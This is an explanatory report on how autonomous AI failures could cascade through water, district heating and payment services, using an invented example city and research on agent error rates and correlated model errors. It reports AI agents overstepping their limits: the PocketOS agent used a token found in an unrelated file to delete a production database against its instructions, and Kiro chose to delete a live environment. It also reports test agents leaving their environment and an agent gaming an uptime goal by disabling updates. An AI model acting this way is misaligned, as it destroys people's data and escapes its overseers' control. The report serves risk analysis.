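# How failures of autonomous AI could cut people off from water, heating and money

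## Essential services, autonomous AI and the meaning of a cascade

An essential service is one that people cannot do without for long, such as drinking water, heating in winter, electricity or a way to pay for food. Companies and cities now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of the work of running these services, from predicting tomorrow's water demand to blocking a suspicious card payment. An autonomous AI system is one that takes actions affecting a service without a person approving each one. When such a system fails, the damage may stay inside one plant, or it may spread to other services that need what the plant supplies. Engineers call that spread a cascade. Cascades happened before AI existed, and much of what engineers know about them comes from floods, power cuts and broken pipes.

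### What makes a service essential

The European Union's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities defines a service as essential if it is crucial for vital functions of society, economic activity, public health and safety, or the environment. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2450* (2023) gives a non-exhaustive list of these services. It includes the supply and distribution of drinking water and the provision of district heating, in which a central plant heats water and pumps it through buried pipes to many buildings. For banks, it lists only taking deposits and lending, not everyday payments such as buying groceries, though a household that cannot access its deposits will soon be unable to pay.

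Under the directive, national authorities judge how serious an outage of a listed service would be by considering how many people use the service, how far other sectors depend on it, how severe and long-lasting the effects could be, how large an area could be affected, and whether users have an alternative. Access is also a matter of social policy, and principle 20 of the European Commission's *European Pillar of Social Rights* gives everyone a right to services such as water, energy, financial services and digital communications.

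This report considers water, heating and access to money together because each runs out in a different way. A buffer is the time a service can keep going after it loses its supply or its control. A water utility's buffer depends on the water in its tanks, and staff can read the level on a gauge. A heating network's buffer depends on the warmth in its pipes and in the walls of the buildings it serves, and it is shorter in cold weather and in badly insulated homes. For money, the buffer depends on the cash people carry or keep at home, and no one knows exactly who has how much.

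Central banks have suggested how much cash households should keep for a payment outage. De Nederlandsche Bank, in its *NFPS advice* (2025), told Dutch consumers to prepare for 72 hours without electronic payments by keeping about €70 in cash per person, and €30 per child. Writing about the Spanish blackout of 2025, Banco de España, in *How do we pay when the power goes out?*, passed on a similar range of €70 to €100 per household member. It is less clear whether households hold that much. Faella and Zamora-Pérez (2025), in *Keep calm and carry cash*, report strong growth in demand for euro banknotes even as the share of cash in daily transactions falls. This suggests that many notes are held in reserve, but it doesn't show who holds them.

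Water, heating and payment services all need electricity and data. Water pumps, the circulation pumps in heating networks and card terminals stop without power. Water and heating operators also need readings from distant pumps and valves, and a bank needs a working connection to its ledger to approve a payment.

### The layers of a control system

A control system is the set of computers, sensors and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and boilers. For example, engineers might want to keep a water main at a target pressure, or setpoint, of 4 bar. If a sensor measures 3.8 bar, a controller compares the reading with the setpoint and speeds up a pump, and the sensor measures again. A separate device, called an interlock, blocks unsafe actions whatever the controller commands, and might stop the pump when the pipe feeding it runs dry.

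Larger plants add more layers above this loop. Engineers usually describe them with the Purdue Model, which numbers the layers from the equipment at level 0 up to the company's offices at levels 4 and 5. The fullest official account of AI at each level is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies, from seven countries in all. Operational technology means the computers and devices that act on physical processes, as opposed to the information technology of an office.

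| Purdue level | What it contains | AI uses that CISA and its partners give as examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Readings for training models and for spotting unusual behaviour |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | Light, pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Software and screens for watching and steering one process | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
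| 3: site-wide supervision | Software for a whole site or region, with an archive of past readings | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems for managing the company | AI agents and language models that improve workflows; analysis of plant and office data, including threat detection |

Most of these uses involve watching, sorting and recommending. A model comes close to moving equipment only at level 1. According to CISA and its partners, predictive models, which learn patterns from past data, typically work at levels 0 to 3, while large language models, which produce text in response to requests, typically work in the business layers on data that the plant exports. The table includes both established and potential uses and is not a survey of what utilities have installed. The agencies also say that suppliers now build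 AI directly into industrial devices, some of which may need an internet connection to function. The agencies expect more devices that can modify control.

Thermostats and rule-based industrial controllers have long acted without human approval, and an engineer can read the controllers' rules line by line. A machine-learning model derives its behaviour from data, so there is no such list of rules to read. Developers of language models also usually add some randomness, so the same input can produce different outputs.

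The Purdue Model fits banks badly because they have no industrial equipment, such as pumps, to control. Their nearest equivalent to a plant is the ledger of accounts, and the programs around it approve, delay or refuse transactions. A fraud model that freezes an account affects the service as directly as a controller that closes a valve.

### How much authority an AI can hold

The layer shows where an AI system sits. How much the system may do there is a separate decision. An AI system for the pumps that fill a town's water tank overnight, for example, could be allowed to do very little or a great deal.

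1. Forecasting. The AI predicts tomorrow's demand, and a person plans the pumping.
2. Advising. The AI recommends starting a second pump at 2 a.m., and an operator accepts or rejects the recommendation.
3. Setting targets within limits. The AI changes the setpoint for the tank level, inside a range that engineers have fixed, and ordinary controllers do the rest.
4. Direct control. The AI itself starts pumps and opens valves.
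5. Changing software or settings. An AI agent rewrites a controller's program, moves an alarm threshold or installs an update.

An AI agent is an autonomous system, usually built on a language model, that plans steps and uses software tools to reach a goal. Unlike a model in direct control, which can choose a bad action only from a fixed set, an agent with the right permissions can change the set of available actions, and perhaps also the limits that engineers wrote to contain the other systems.

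In practice, autonomy can begin before the AI formally sets targets. If a scheduling program reads the forecast and starts the pumps without anyone checking, the forecast already controls the pumps. An operator who has accepted every recommendation for a year adds little protection. CISA and its partners warn about this kind of reliance and advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop.

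An AI system's layer also doesn't determine its authority. An agent in the business network with permission to change controller settings can do far more harm than a small model inside one controller that holds a single pump in a safe state. To know what an AI system could break, an operator therefore has to trace its permissions as well as its layer.

Manual fallback means running the service by hand or with simple automation after the AI or its network is gone. Intervention time is the time people need to notice a failure, understand it, decide and act. A service survives an AI failure without interruption if the buffer outlasts the intervention time and the fallback works. For example, if a crew needs eight hours to find a fault, a tank with six hours of water will run out first.

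### Four kinds of dependency

A dependency is one service's need for something another supplies, such as power, data or payment. When two services depend on each other, engineers call it interdependency. *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) provides the classification that most later work uses. It describes four kinds of interdependency, which can overlap. Penn State World Campus reprints the definitions in a course on health care systems.

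A dependency is physical when one service needs the material output of another. For example, a district heating plant needs electricity for its pumps, and if it also generates electricity for the grid, the plant and the grid depend on each other.

A dependency is cyber when the state of a service depends on information that arrives over a network. The Virginia Department of Emergency Management gives the example of the supervisory computers that manage water treatment. A plant can have enough water, power and chemicals and still stop if those computers receive false readings or none at all.

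Geographic dependency arises when systems are in the same place. One landslide can break both a water pipeline and a power line that share a corridor, although neither relies on the other to work.

Logical dependencies are those that are not physical, cyber or geographic, and they often arise from human decisions. Rinaldi and colleagues give the example of holidaymakers crowding the roads when petrol is cheap. In banking, a rumour that cards will stop working can send thousands of people to cash machines, which then run out of cash even though every machine and network is working.

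Logical dependencies are the hardest to find in advance because they involve no cable or pipe that would appear on a map. AI systems add a different difficulty, since two otherwise unconnected utilities may rent the same model from the same supplier without either knowing that the other does.

### Cascades and common causes

A cascade is a failure in one part that causes failures in other parts that depend on it. CIPedia's *Cascading Failure* takes its definition from Rinaldi and colleagues: a disruption in one infrastructure makes a component fail in a second, which then disrupts the second infrastructure. Grid engineers use the word more narrowly, for the uncontrolled loss of one element of the power system after another. The broader meaning suits a city, where a power cut may stop the water pumps and, in time, the businesses that need water.

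A common-cause failure happens when several parts fail together because they share a weakness, without one causing the other. The International Atomic Energy Agency, quoted in CIPedia's *Common Cause Failure*, defines it as the failure of two or more systems, structures or parts due to a single event or cause. The usual example is a hurricane that blocks roads and brings down power and telephone lines. Geographic dependency is therefore hardly a dependency, and CIPedia calls it an incorrect term for common-cause failure.

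Services that fail together may therefore not have caused one another's failures. Suppose a waterworks stops at 6:00, and a heating plant that uses town water to top up its pipes stops at 6:02. If the town has twelve hours of water in its tanks and the plant's taps were still running at 6:02, lack of water cannot have stopped the plant. An investigator would do better to check whether both plants lost power from the same line or received the same faulty software update overnight. To establish a cascade, the investigator needs a dependency between the two services, a delay that fits the buffer, and good grounds to think that the second service would have kept running if the first had not failed.

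The remedy depends on this distinction. A bigger tank protects the heating plant against a failure at the waterworks, but not against the same fault in the plant's own controller.

One event can contain both patterns. *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) describes a case from Rome in 2004. A pipe carrying water to a cooling plant broke and flooded a major telecommunications node. The main power supply failed, water kept the backup generators from starting, and the batteries were damaged. Repair crews then had to shut down the cooling, so equipment overheated. Fiumicino airport closed its check-in, banks and post offices suffered delays, and the power distributor ACEA lost remote monitoring and control of its network. The failure cascaded from the telecommunications node to each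 of these organisations, but not between the banks and ACEA, which had both lost the same supplier. ACEA's recorded loss of monitoring and control was less severe than a blackout.

Stergiopoulos and colleagues describe a chain of dependencies with a short formula:

R = L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ × Iₙ

R is the risk to the last service in the chain, each L is the likelihood that the failure passes one link, and Iₙ is the impact on that last service, on a scale from 1 to 9. If each link had an even chance of passing the failure on (an invented figure), a failure would cross four links one time in sixteen. This fits a finding they cite from a collection of media-reported incidents, that cascades between infrastructures are more frequent than expected but seldom reach services four or five links away. Most start in energy or in information and communications technology, because so many other services depend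 directly on those two. Press reports probably miss some small, distant effects, so the true chains may be somewhat longer.

The multiplication applies only to a failure that has to travel link by link. A shared weakness can strike every service at once. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review by researchers at CSIRO in Australia, argue that shared software, common models and synchronised automation can open paths for failure that maps of physical connections do not show. They class all of this as cascade risk, but part of it is common-cause failure. For example, two water utilities that run the same flawed model will go wrong together even if no pipe or cable joins them. It would be a true cascade if one company's AI sent a false forecast to another company's AI, which then acted on it.

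Each link in a cascade also needs its own evidence. Proof that an AI system shut down a pump, for example, does not establish that anyone went without water. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point about much more extreme outcomes, but it also applies to a single town.

### The example city

An invented city makes it possible to follow a failure hour by hour. It has 200,000 residents in 90,000 homes, 45,000 of which are on district heating. Residents and businesses use 30,000 cubic metres of water a day, or 150 litres per resident, and the utility can store 15,000 cubic metres. About 150,000 adults have bank accounts. The city is in the middle of a week at minus 10 °C.

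Full water tanks last twelve hours at average use. They would run out sooner if the failure came in the evening with the tanks half empty, or if frozen pipes burst, and would last about a day if people halved their consumption. The cash buffer is less certain. If each account holder kept the €70 that the Dutch central bank advises, the city's households would hold €10.5 million in notes and coins, but a household with no cash would have no buffer even on the first morning. How long homes stay warm depends on the buildings, and at minus 10 °C they start to cool as soon as the pumps stop. The 45,000 homes outside the district heating network are also at risk, because gas boilers and heat pumps need electricity.

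## How an autonomous AI system starts a failure

A failure that starts inside an autonomous AI system can be harder to spot than a burst pipe or a fallen power line, which usually sets off an alarm. The software may be running without errors and doing only what its designers allowed. Such a failure can start without an attacker, through wrong or outdated readings, a goal that leaves out something important, a faulty setting or update, or an AI agent that goes beyond its task.

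*From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) sorts AI failures into eleven layers, from hardware and power supply at the bottom to the planning of agents at the top. Faults can move between layers. For example, a memory error in a processor can corrupt the numbers that make up a model, which then gives wrong answers without crashing. The paper's examples from power grids, factories and buildings are illustrations, not accident reports.

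### Readings that no longer match the plant

A controller acts only on its sensor readings. Suppose that in the example city a pressure sensor on a water main sticks at 4.2 bar while the setpoint is 4.0 (both numbers are invented). The controller slows the pump to lower the pressure. The reading does not change, so the controller slows the pump again, and the real pressure keeps falling while the operator's screen shows a steady 4.2 bar. An ordinary controller without AI would do the same. A second sensor with its own low-pressure alarm protects the main.

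An AI model that compares dozens of readings might catch the stuck sensor sooner. But it can also go wrong when every sensor is working, because conditions have changed from those in its training data. Engineers call this drift. A model that learned heating demand from a run of mild winters has few days at minus 10 °C in its training data, and on such a day it might forecast 15% too little heat (again an invented figure). Someone would investigate a forecast of zero, but one that is 15% low would look normal. Lin and Zhang list undetected drift among the typical failures of monitoring. They also describe voltage spikes that corrupt devices in electricity substations, causing AI controllers to miss the signs of an unstable grid.

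Language models can also be misled by outdated documents. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage that locked shoppers out of checkout. Amazon says that in one of the incidents, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also says that none of the other incidents involved AI tools, and that its own systems let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw a draft of an internal document that named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, but the final version left this out. Even by Amazon's account, a tool that could only give advice helped start an incident, because the engineer who was supposed to judge the advice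 followed it.

### Goals that leave something out

An AI system that optimises a number can use any option its designers left open, including ones they overlooked. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from May 2026 with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. The agent might disable security updates because they require restarts. Researchers call this specification gaming. Uptime improves, so the people monitoring it have no reason to look further.

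A water utility could make the same mistake with its tanks. In an invented case from the example city, a scheduling system has to keep the electricity bill as low as possible without letting the tanks fall below 30%. It pumps at night, when power is cheap, and lets the tanks run down to 30% every evening. The bill falls and the taps keep running. But nobody specified that the tanks are also the city's reserve for a power cut. At 30% they hold 4,500 cubic metres, which lasts 3.6 hours at average use, compared with twelve hours for full tanks. The mistake does no harm until something else fails in the evening.

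Instructions in everyday language are even easier to misinterpret. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, warn that agents may take an ambiguous request literally and do something technically correct that the person did not want. For example, an operator who tells an agent to stop the low-pressure alarms wants higher pressure, but the agent could lower the alarm threshold instead.

An AI agent can also lose an instruction partway through a job. Agents on long jobs condense their earlier notes to save space, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, points out that condensing tends to keep information the agent uses repeatedly. A safety rule given in the first hour may be lost because the agent hasn't needed it since.

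### Faulty settings and updates

Operators often change settings and install updates, usually without trouble. Lin and Zhang's examples of harmful changes include a firmware bug in power inverter controls that makes it harder to feed renewable energy into the grid, and a software update that freezes a building's heating and ventilation system. Such a fault can go unnoticed because the new software installs and starts normally, and the bug appears only under a particular load or at a particular time. A new version of an AI model may also do better than the old one on the supplier's tests but worse on one town's pipe network, and the supplier may send it to many operators at once.

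Permissions are also settings, and an account with too much access causes no visible problems until a person or program uses the extra access. Excessive access contributed to both of the following outages.

### Agents that go beyond their task

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and online services to other companies. One of its systems was down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025, according to a Financial Times report that cited four people familiar with the matter and that GeekWire summarises. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the software ran. Rebuilding is a common way to fix a fault in a test system that nobody is using. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the AI tools reportedly had operator-level permissions, and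 that AWS did not then require a second engineer to review such changes.

Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, not AI. It said someone had misconfigured a role, which could happen with any developer tool or by hand. By its account, the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that the second outage affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

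The 13-hour figure comes from the newspaper's unnamed sources, since Amazon's statement gives no duration. The two accounts of the cause differ less than they seem to. Amazon doesn't dispute that Kiro deleted the environment, and the press reports also describe very broad permissions. A person with the same role could have deleted the environment too, but Kiro chose deletion as the repair. A utility that hands maintenance to an agent has to solve both problems, overly broad permissions and an agent that may choose a destructive repair.

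The other outage is better documented, because the customer and the cloud provider both published accounts. PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent was doing a routine task on 24 April 2026 in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent was the tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. When it ran into a credential that did not match, it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

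To delete the volume, the agent needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token for adding and removing web domains, without realising that it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent a single command, and the live customer database stored in the volume disappeared within nine seconds. Crane says the backups were lost too, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

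The agent's instructions included a rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested. When Crane asked why it had run the command, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. This explanation is plausible, but the language model wrote it after the deletion, so it is weak evidence of what led to the command.

Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, that the AI agent's token was valid and that Railway's system handled its command to delete the volume like a request from any automated script. A person who deletes a volume through Railway's website has 48 hours to undo it. The agent used an older route that had no such delay, and Railway has since added the delay to that route.

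On the Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. In his own post, however, Crane wrote that he had waited 30 hours without learning whether Railway could recover the data. By the time he finished writing, the rental firms were working again from a three-month-old backup. Railway had restored the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab says that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters.

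The lasting damage was therefore smaller than Crane feared, but undoing what the agent had done in nine seconds still took days. No one can notice, understand and stop a command in that time. Only a limit on what the token allowed, or a delay like the one on the website, would have helped.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Some researchers quoted in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026) attribute this to weak test security and to goals that people had set.

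### How errors grow over many steps

A job for an agent may take dozens of steps, each building on the ones before. Suppose that every step has the same small chance of error, ε, that errors are independent, and that one error spoils the job. The chance of finishing a job of T steps correctly is then:

P = (1 − ε)ᵀ

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes 20 steps without error about 82% of the time, and 100 steps about 37% of the time.

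Real agents follow this formula loosely. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on tasks of increasing length. Their average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, and was 52.1% on very long ones. The long tasks had about four times as many steps as the short ones, so the formula predicts a success rate of roughly the short-task rate to the fourth power. For one model, Qwen3 30B, the prediction is 33% and the actual rate was 22.2%. For the ten-model average, the prediction is about 34% and the actual rate was 50.5%. Three of the models stayed at 79% or better on the longest tasks.

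An agent can do worse than the formula predicts if its error rate rises during the job. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after a first error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that agents fail on long tasks because a single early mistake goes uncaught, not because they make more mistakes than on short tasks. Both findings can be true if an early mistake causes most of the drop in accuracy.

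An agent can also succeed more often than the formula predicts if its errors cluster, because many mistakes then fall in a few runs and the rest have none. *The Horizon Gap* treats the formula as a baseline, not a confirmed law, and describes outcomes that tend to be either fine or badly off course. This is a problem for a utility because a long series of clean runs is poor evidence of how bad the next failure will be.

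The delay before anyone sees a symptom matters as much as the error rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded hops between the origin of an error and its first symptom. In one collection of failures, an invented fact surfaced after a median of 5 steps and a wrong decision after 6. A misread observation, the closest of the three to a bad sensor reading in a plant, took 8.5 steps, although this figure comes from only ten runs. In one of the agent systems, Magentic-One, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence that contradicted the mistake, but the system never used it.

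### Errors that pass between agents

Developers often divide a job among several agents, so that one agent's output becomes another's input. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some of the information agents receive is false. They built six kinds of agent team, including a simple chain, a vote, a debate and a mesh, and ran each with three sizes of the Qwen language model on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They gave the same factual error either to every agent that read the shared task material or to just one agent.

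Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all agents shared the error, and by only about 2 to 4 points when a single agent had it. The largest model gave the most correct answers when nobody had tampered with the material, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when all agents received the false fact. The loss also depended on the team's design. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in a team whose agents gave each other feedback.

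In the previous section's terms, the shared error is a common-cause failure, and the single error could start a cascade. In this experiment, the shared error did far more damage, and most errors that entered at one agent did not change the final answer.

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 500 chains of two or three agents writing about ten subjects, such as photosynthesis and blockchain. The study scored each agent's text from 0 to 1 for unsupported or false claims. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, so the later agents removed more errors than they added. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, which suggests that the rewriting lost some correct facts.

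Each agent in these chains had the original question as well as the earlier answers. The agents that Yu and colleagues left alone in the single-error condition also had clean material. Together, the two experiments suggest that an error dies out more easily when later agents can check it against an independent source. A chain in which each agent receives only the previous agent's conclusion would lack this protection. Neither experiment tested agents that control equipment.

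Supervision can also reduce the spread of errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) measured how much groups of agents multiply the errors of a single agent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes its factors as 17.2 for agents that work separately and 4.4 for agents under a central coordinator. For example, if five agents each get their part of a job wrong 2% of the time and nobody checks, the combined result is wrong 9.6% of the time. A coordinator that catches three quarters of the errors reduces this to about 2.5%.

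By the same reasoning, separate agents cannot multiply errors by more than their own number, so a factor of 17.2 requires at least 18 agents or another source of error. One possible source is that the study gave every arrangement the same total amount of text to reason with, so each agent in a group had less than a lone agent. A statistical model in the same study, fitted to 260 configurations, also shows no clear link between error amplification and final performance. The 17.2 figure is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a real plant.

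The most detailed official description of a cascade among agents is a scenario under "structural risks" in the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. One agent plans, another retrieves information and a third carries out actions, and they pass tasks to each other without strong checks. A small coordination flaw makes them repeatedly replan and hand over the same unclear tasks. The extra messages and tool calls strain the computers until parts of the system begin to fail. Some agents then invent results, which agents further along accept as true. With the system weakened, one agent picks a malicious or badly configured outside tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system and exposes sensitive data.

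The scenario is hypothetical. Its early stages need no attacker, and they match the common path that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes in its failed runs, where one agent forms a false belief and sends it to another, and an agent then acts on it. The guidance is mainly about information systems, and such a cascade would reach a pump only if one of the agents could send commands to it. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

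### Which failures can reach physical equipment

| How the failure starts | How it could reach a pump, valve or boiler | Where it would otherwise stop |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings or drift | The AI sets targets or runs the equipment itself | A forecast that an operator can reject |
| A goal that leaves something out | The AI chooses setpoints that are within limits but use up the reserve | A recommendation or a report |
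| A faulty setting or update | The change goes into a controller on site | Office software, such as billing or planning |
| An agent beyond its task | The agent finds a login that works on controllers | Files, databases and cloud services |
| Errors between agents | An agent in the group can write to a controller | A wrong document or message |

Bad readings and incomplete goals affect equipment most directly, because the AI system needs no access beyond what its normal work requires. Interlocks protect against only some of the results. For example, they would not react to a tank that is 30% full every evening, because every value is within its limits.

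The Kiro and PocketOS failures affected only software and data. The same would usually be true of a failure by an agent in a utility's office, as long as the office network cannot send commands to the plant. But the PocketOS agent used a token it found in a file unrelated to its task, and an agent in a utility's office could similarly reach the control system if it found a forgotten password on an office computer.

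A failure that affects only business software can still shut down a service. The rental firms had cars and customers on that Saturday but did not know who had booked what. Banks are even more exposed, because their ledger is business software.

How hard a failure is to repair also depends on the kind of system. Railway could restore a deleted database from data it still held, but if a heating plant stops long enough for pipes to freeze and burst, crews have to find and mend each burst pipe.

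## Why the same failure can strike many operators at once

A water utility with three controllers expects two to keep working if one fails. Utilities across a country expect only a few of them to be in trouble on any given day, so that neighbours can lend crews and pumps. Both expectations assume that failures are independent, meaning that one failure does not make another more likely. Operators that buy from the same suppliers cannot rely on that assumption.

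### What operators share

In the example city, the waterworks, the heating company and the largest bank have different owners and staff, but they could still share much of what keeps them running. The faults in this table are invented examples.

| What they share | What could go wrong | How it reaches several operators |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model | A new version forecasts badly in extreme cold | Every utility that rents the model plans for too little demand on the same morning |
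| A cloud region, meaning a group of data centres from which one provider sells computing | The region loses power or its network connection | AI systems that run there stop answering all their users |
| A control-system vendor | A bug in the controllers appears only under a certain load | Pumps and boilers at many plants stop on the same peak day |
| Security software | An update crashes the computers it protects | Operators in several companies lose their screens |
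| A data feed | A weather service publishes a forecast that is too mild | Heating companies with different AI models all prepare too little heat |

Thapa and colleagues include training data, model weights, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels in an AI system's supply chain. They warn that an attacker who compromises this chain can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same risk. An accidental fault in the chain would spread to those organisations in the same way.

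Operators with different software suppliers can still fail together if those suppliers run their models in the same cloud region, as a heating company's and a waterworks' might. Competitors can share a region too. According to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026), a power fault at a London data centre on 20 October 2026 affected 38 Google Cloud services. Customers of Revolut and Lloyds had trouble with their banking apps, and Revolut's card payments and transfers were disrupted across Europe. The fault also affected court video systems and delivery services.

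### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose a plant has three controllers, any one of which can run it alone, and each fails on average once in 100 years (an invented figure). In any one year, each has about a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

That is one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each controller's failures come from something that strikes all three, such as a bad update. Reliability engineers call this fraction the beta factor, or β. With β = 0.1, each controller has a 0.9% chance of failing on its own, and there is a 0.1% chance that a shared cause stops all three:

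P ≈ β × 0.01 + ((1 − β) × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001 + 0.0000007

The chance that all the controllers fail together is about one in a thousand. That is a thousand times higher than it would be without shared causes, although each controller is as reliable as before. Almost all of the risk comes from shared causes, so halving the rate at which controllers fail on their own would hardly reduce it. Even if only one failure in a hundred has a shared cause, the chance is about one in 10,000.

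The true gap is even wider, because three independent failures in the same year would rarely overlap. If each repair takes a day, the chance that all three controllers are down at the same moment during a year is about one in 44 billion. A shared cause stops all three together, so the chance of it doing so stays at one in a thousand.

The beta factor is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always stops every controller, whereas a real bug might stop two out of three. More detailed models give separate probabilities for two failures, three failures and so on. The simplification matters most for large groups. With β = 0.1, the formula gives about a one in a thousand chance that all the controllers fail together, whether there are three or 300. That may be right for 300 identical controllers that receive the same updates, but it is far too pessimistic for 300 from a dozen manufacturers.

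β is also hard to estimate. Engineers use records of past failures, or checklists that score how alike the parts are and how well the plant separates them. Few utilities have run autonomous AI long enough to have useful records. β may also change with conditions. Two forecasting models could make unrelated mistakes all autumn and then both fail in the first deep frost, because neither was trained on data from one.

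### Whether different models make the same mistakes

An operator could try to lower β by having a second AI model from another company check the first one. This works only if the two models make different mistakes. Researchers have tested the idea on language models, mostly with exam questions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong. The two models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random guessing among the wrong answers would give 13%, and 60% of the time on the second, where guessing would give 33%.

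Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. Choosing both models because they came from different companies would have given a buyer almost no protection against shared errors.

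Taking a vote among many models does not necessarily prevent shared failures. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote didn't show which one.

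For an operator, the worst case is that every model fails on the same problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this for 67 models from 21 providers, including the strongest public models of mid-2026. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based only on how strongly each pair's errors were correlated predicted about 2.3%, so pairwise comparisons can make a large group look safer than it is. Because the 5.2% rests on only 17 problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. On coding tasks the rate was 7.9%.

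Numerical estimates are closer to what a utility needs from a forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested how well three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, predicted the outcomes of 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. The correlation for human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities. After allowing for a few extreme questions, the correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65, and they tended to miss in the same direction. This matters for heating because a region can share spare heat or fuel when some forecasts are too high and others too low, but has none to share when all of them are too low.

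Some pairs of models do make different mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as between two of Google's Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. The leading models were more accurate on this test, so an operator who wants an independent check may have to accept a less accurate checker.

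None of these experiments tested systems that run water, heating or payments. Many utilities use small predictive models trained on local data, and two towns' models may share fewer errors than two language models trained on much the same text. A shared weakness also causes simultaneous failures only if operators meet the difficult situation at the same time. This is likely for heating, because a cold front covers many towns at once.

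### Many agents following one signal

Operators can fail together even when every AI system works properly. If many agents respond sensibly to the same price or forecast, their combined response can be more than a market or network can handle.

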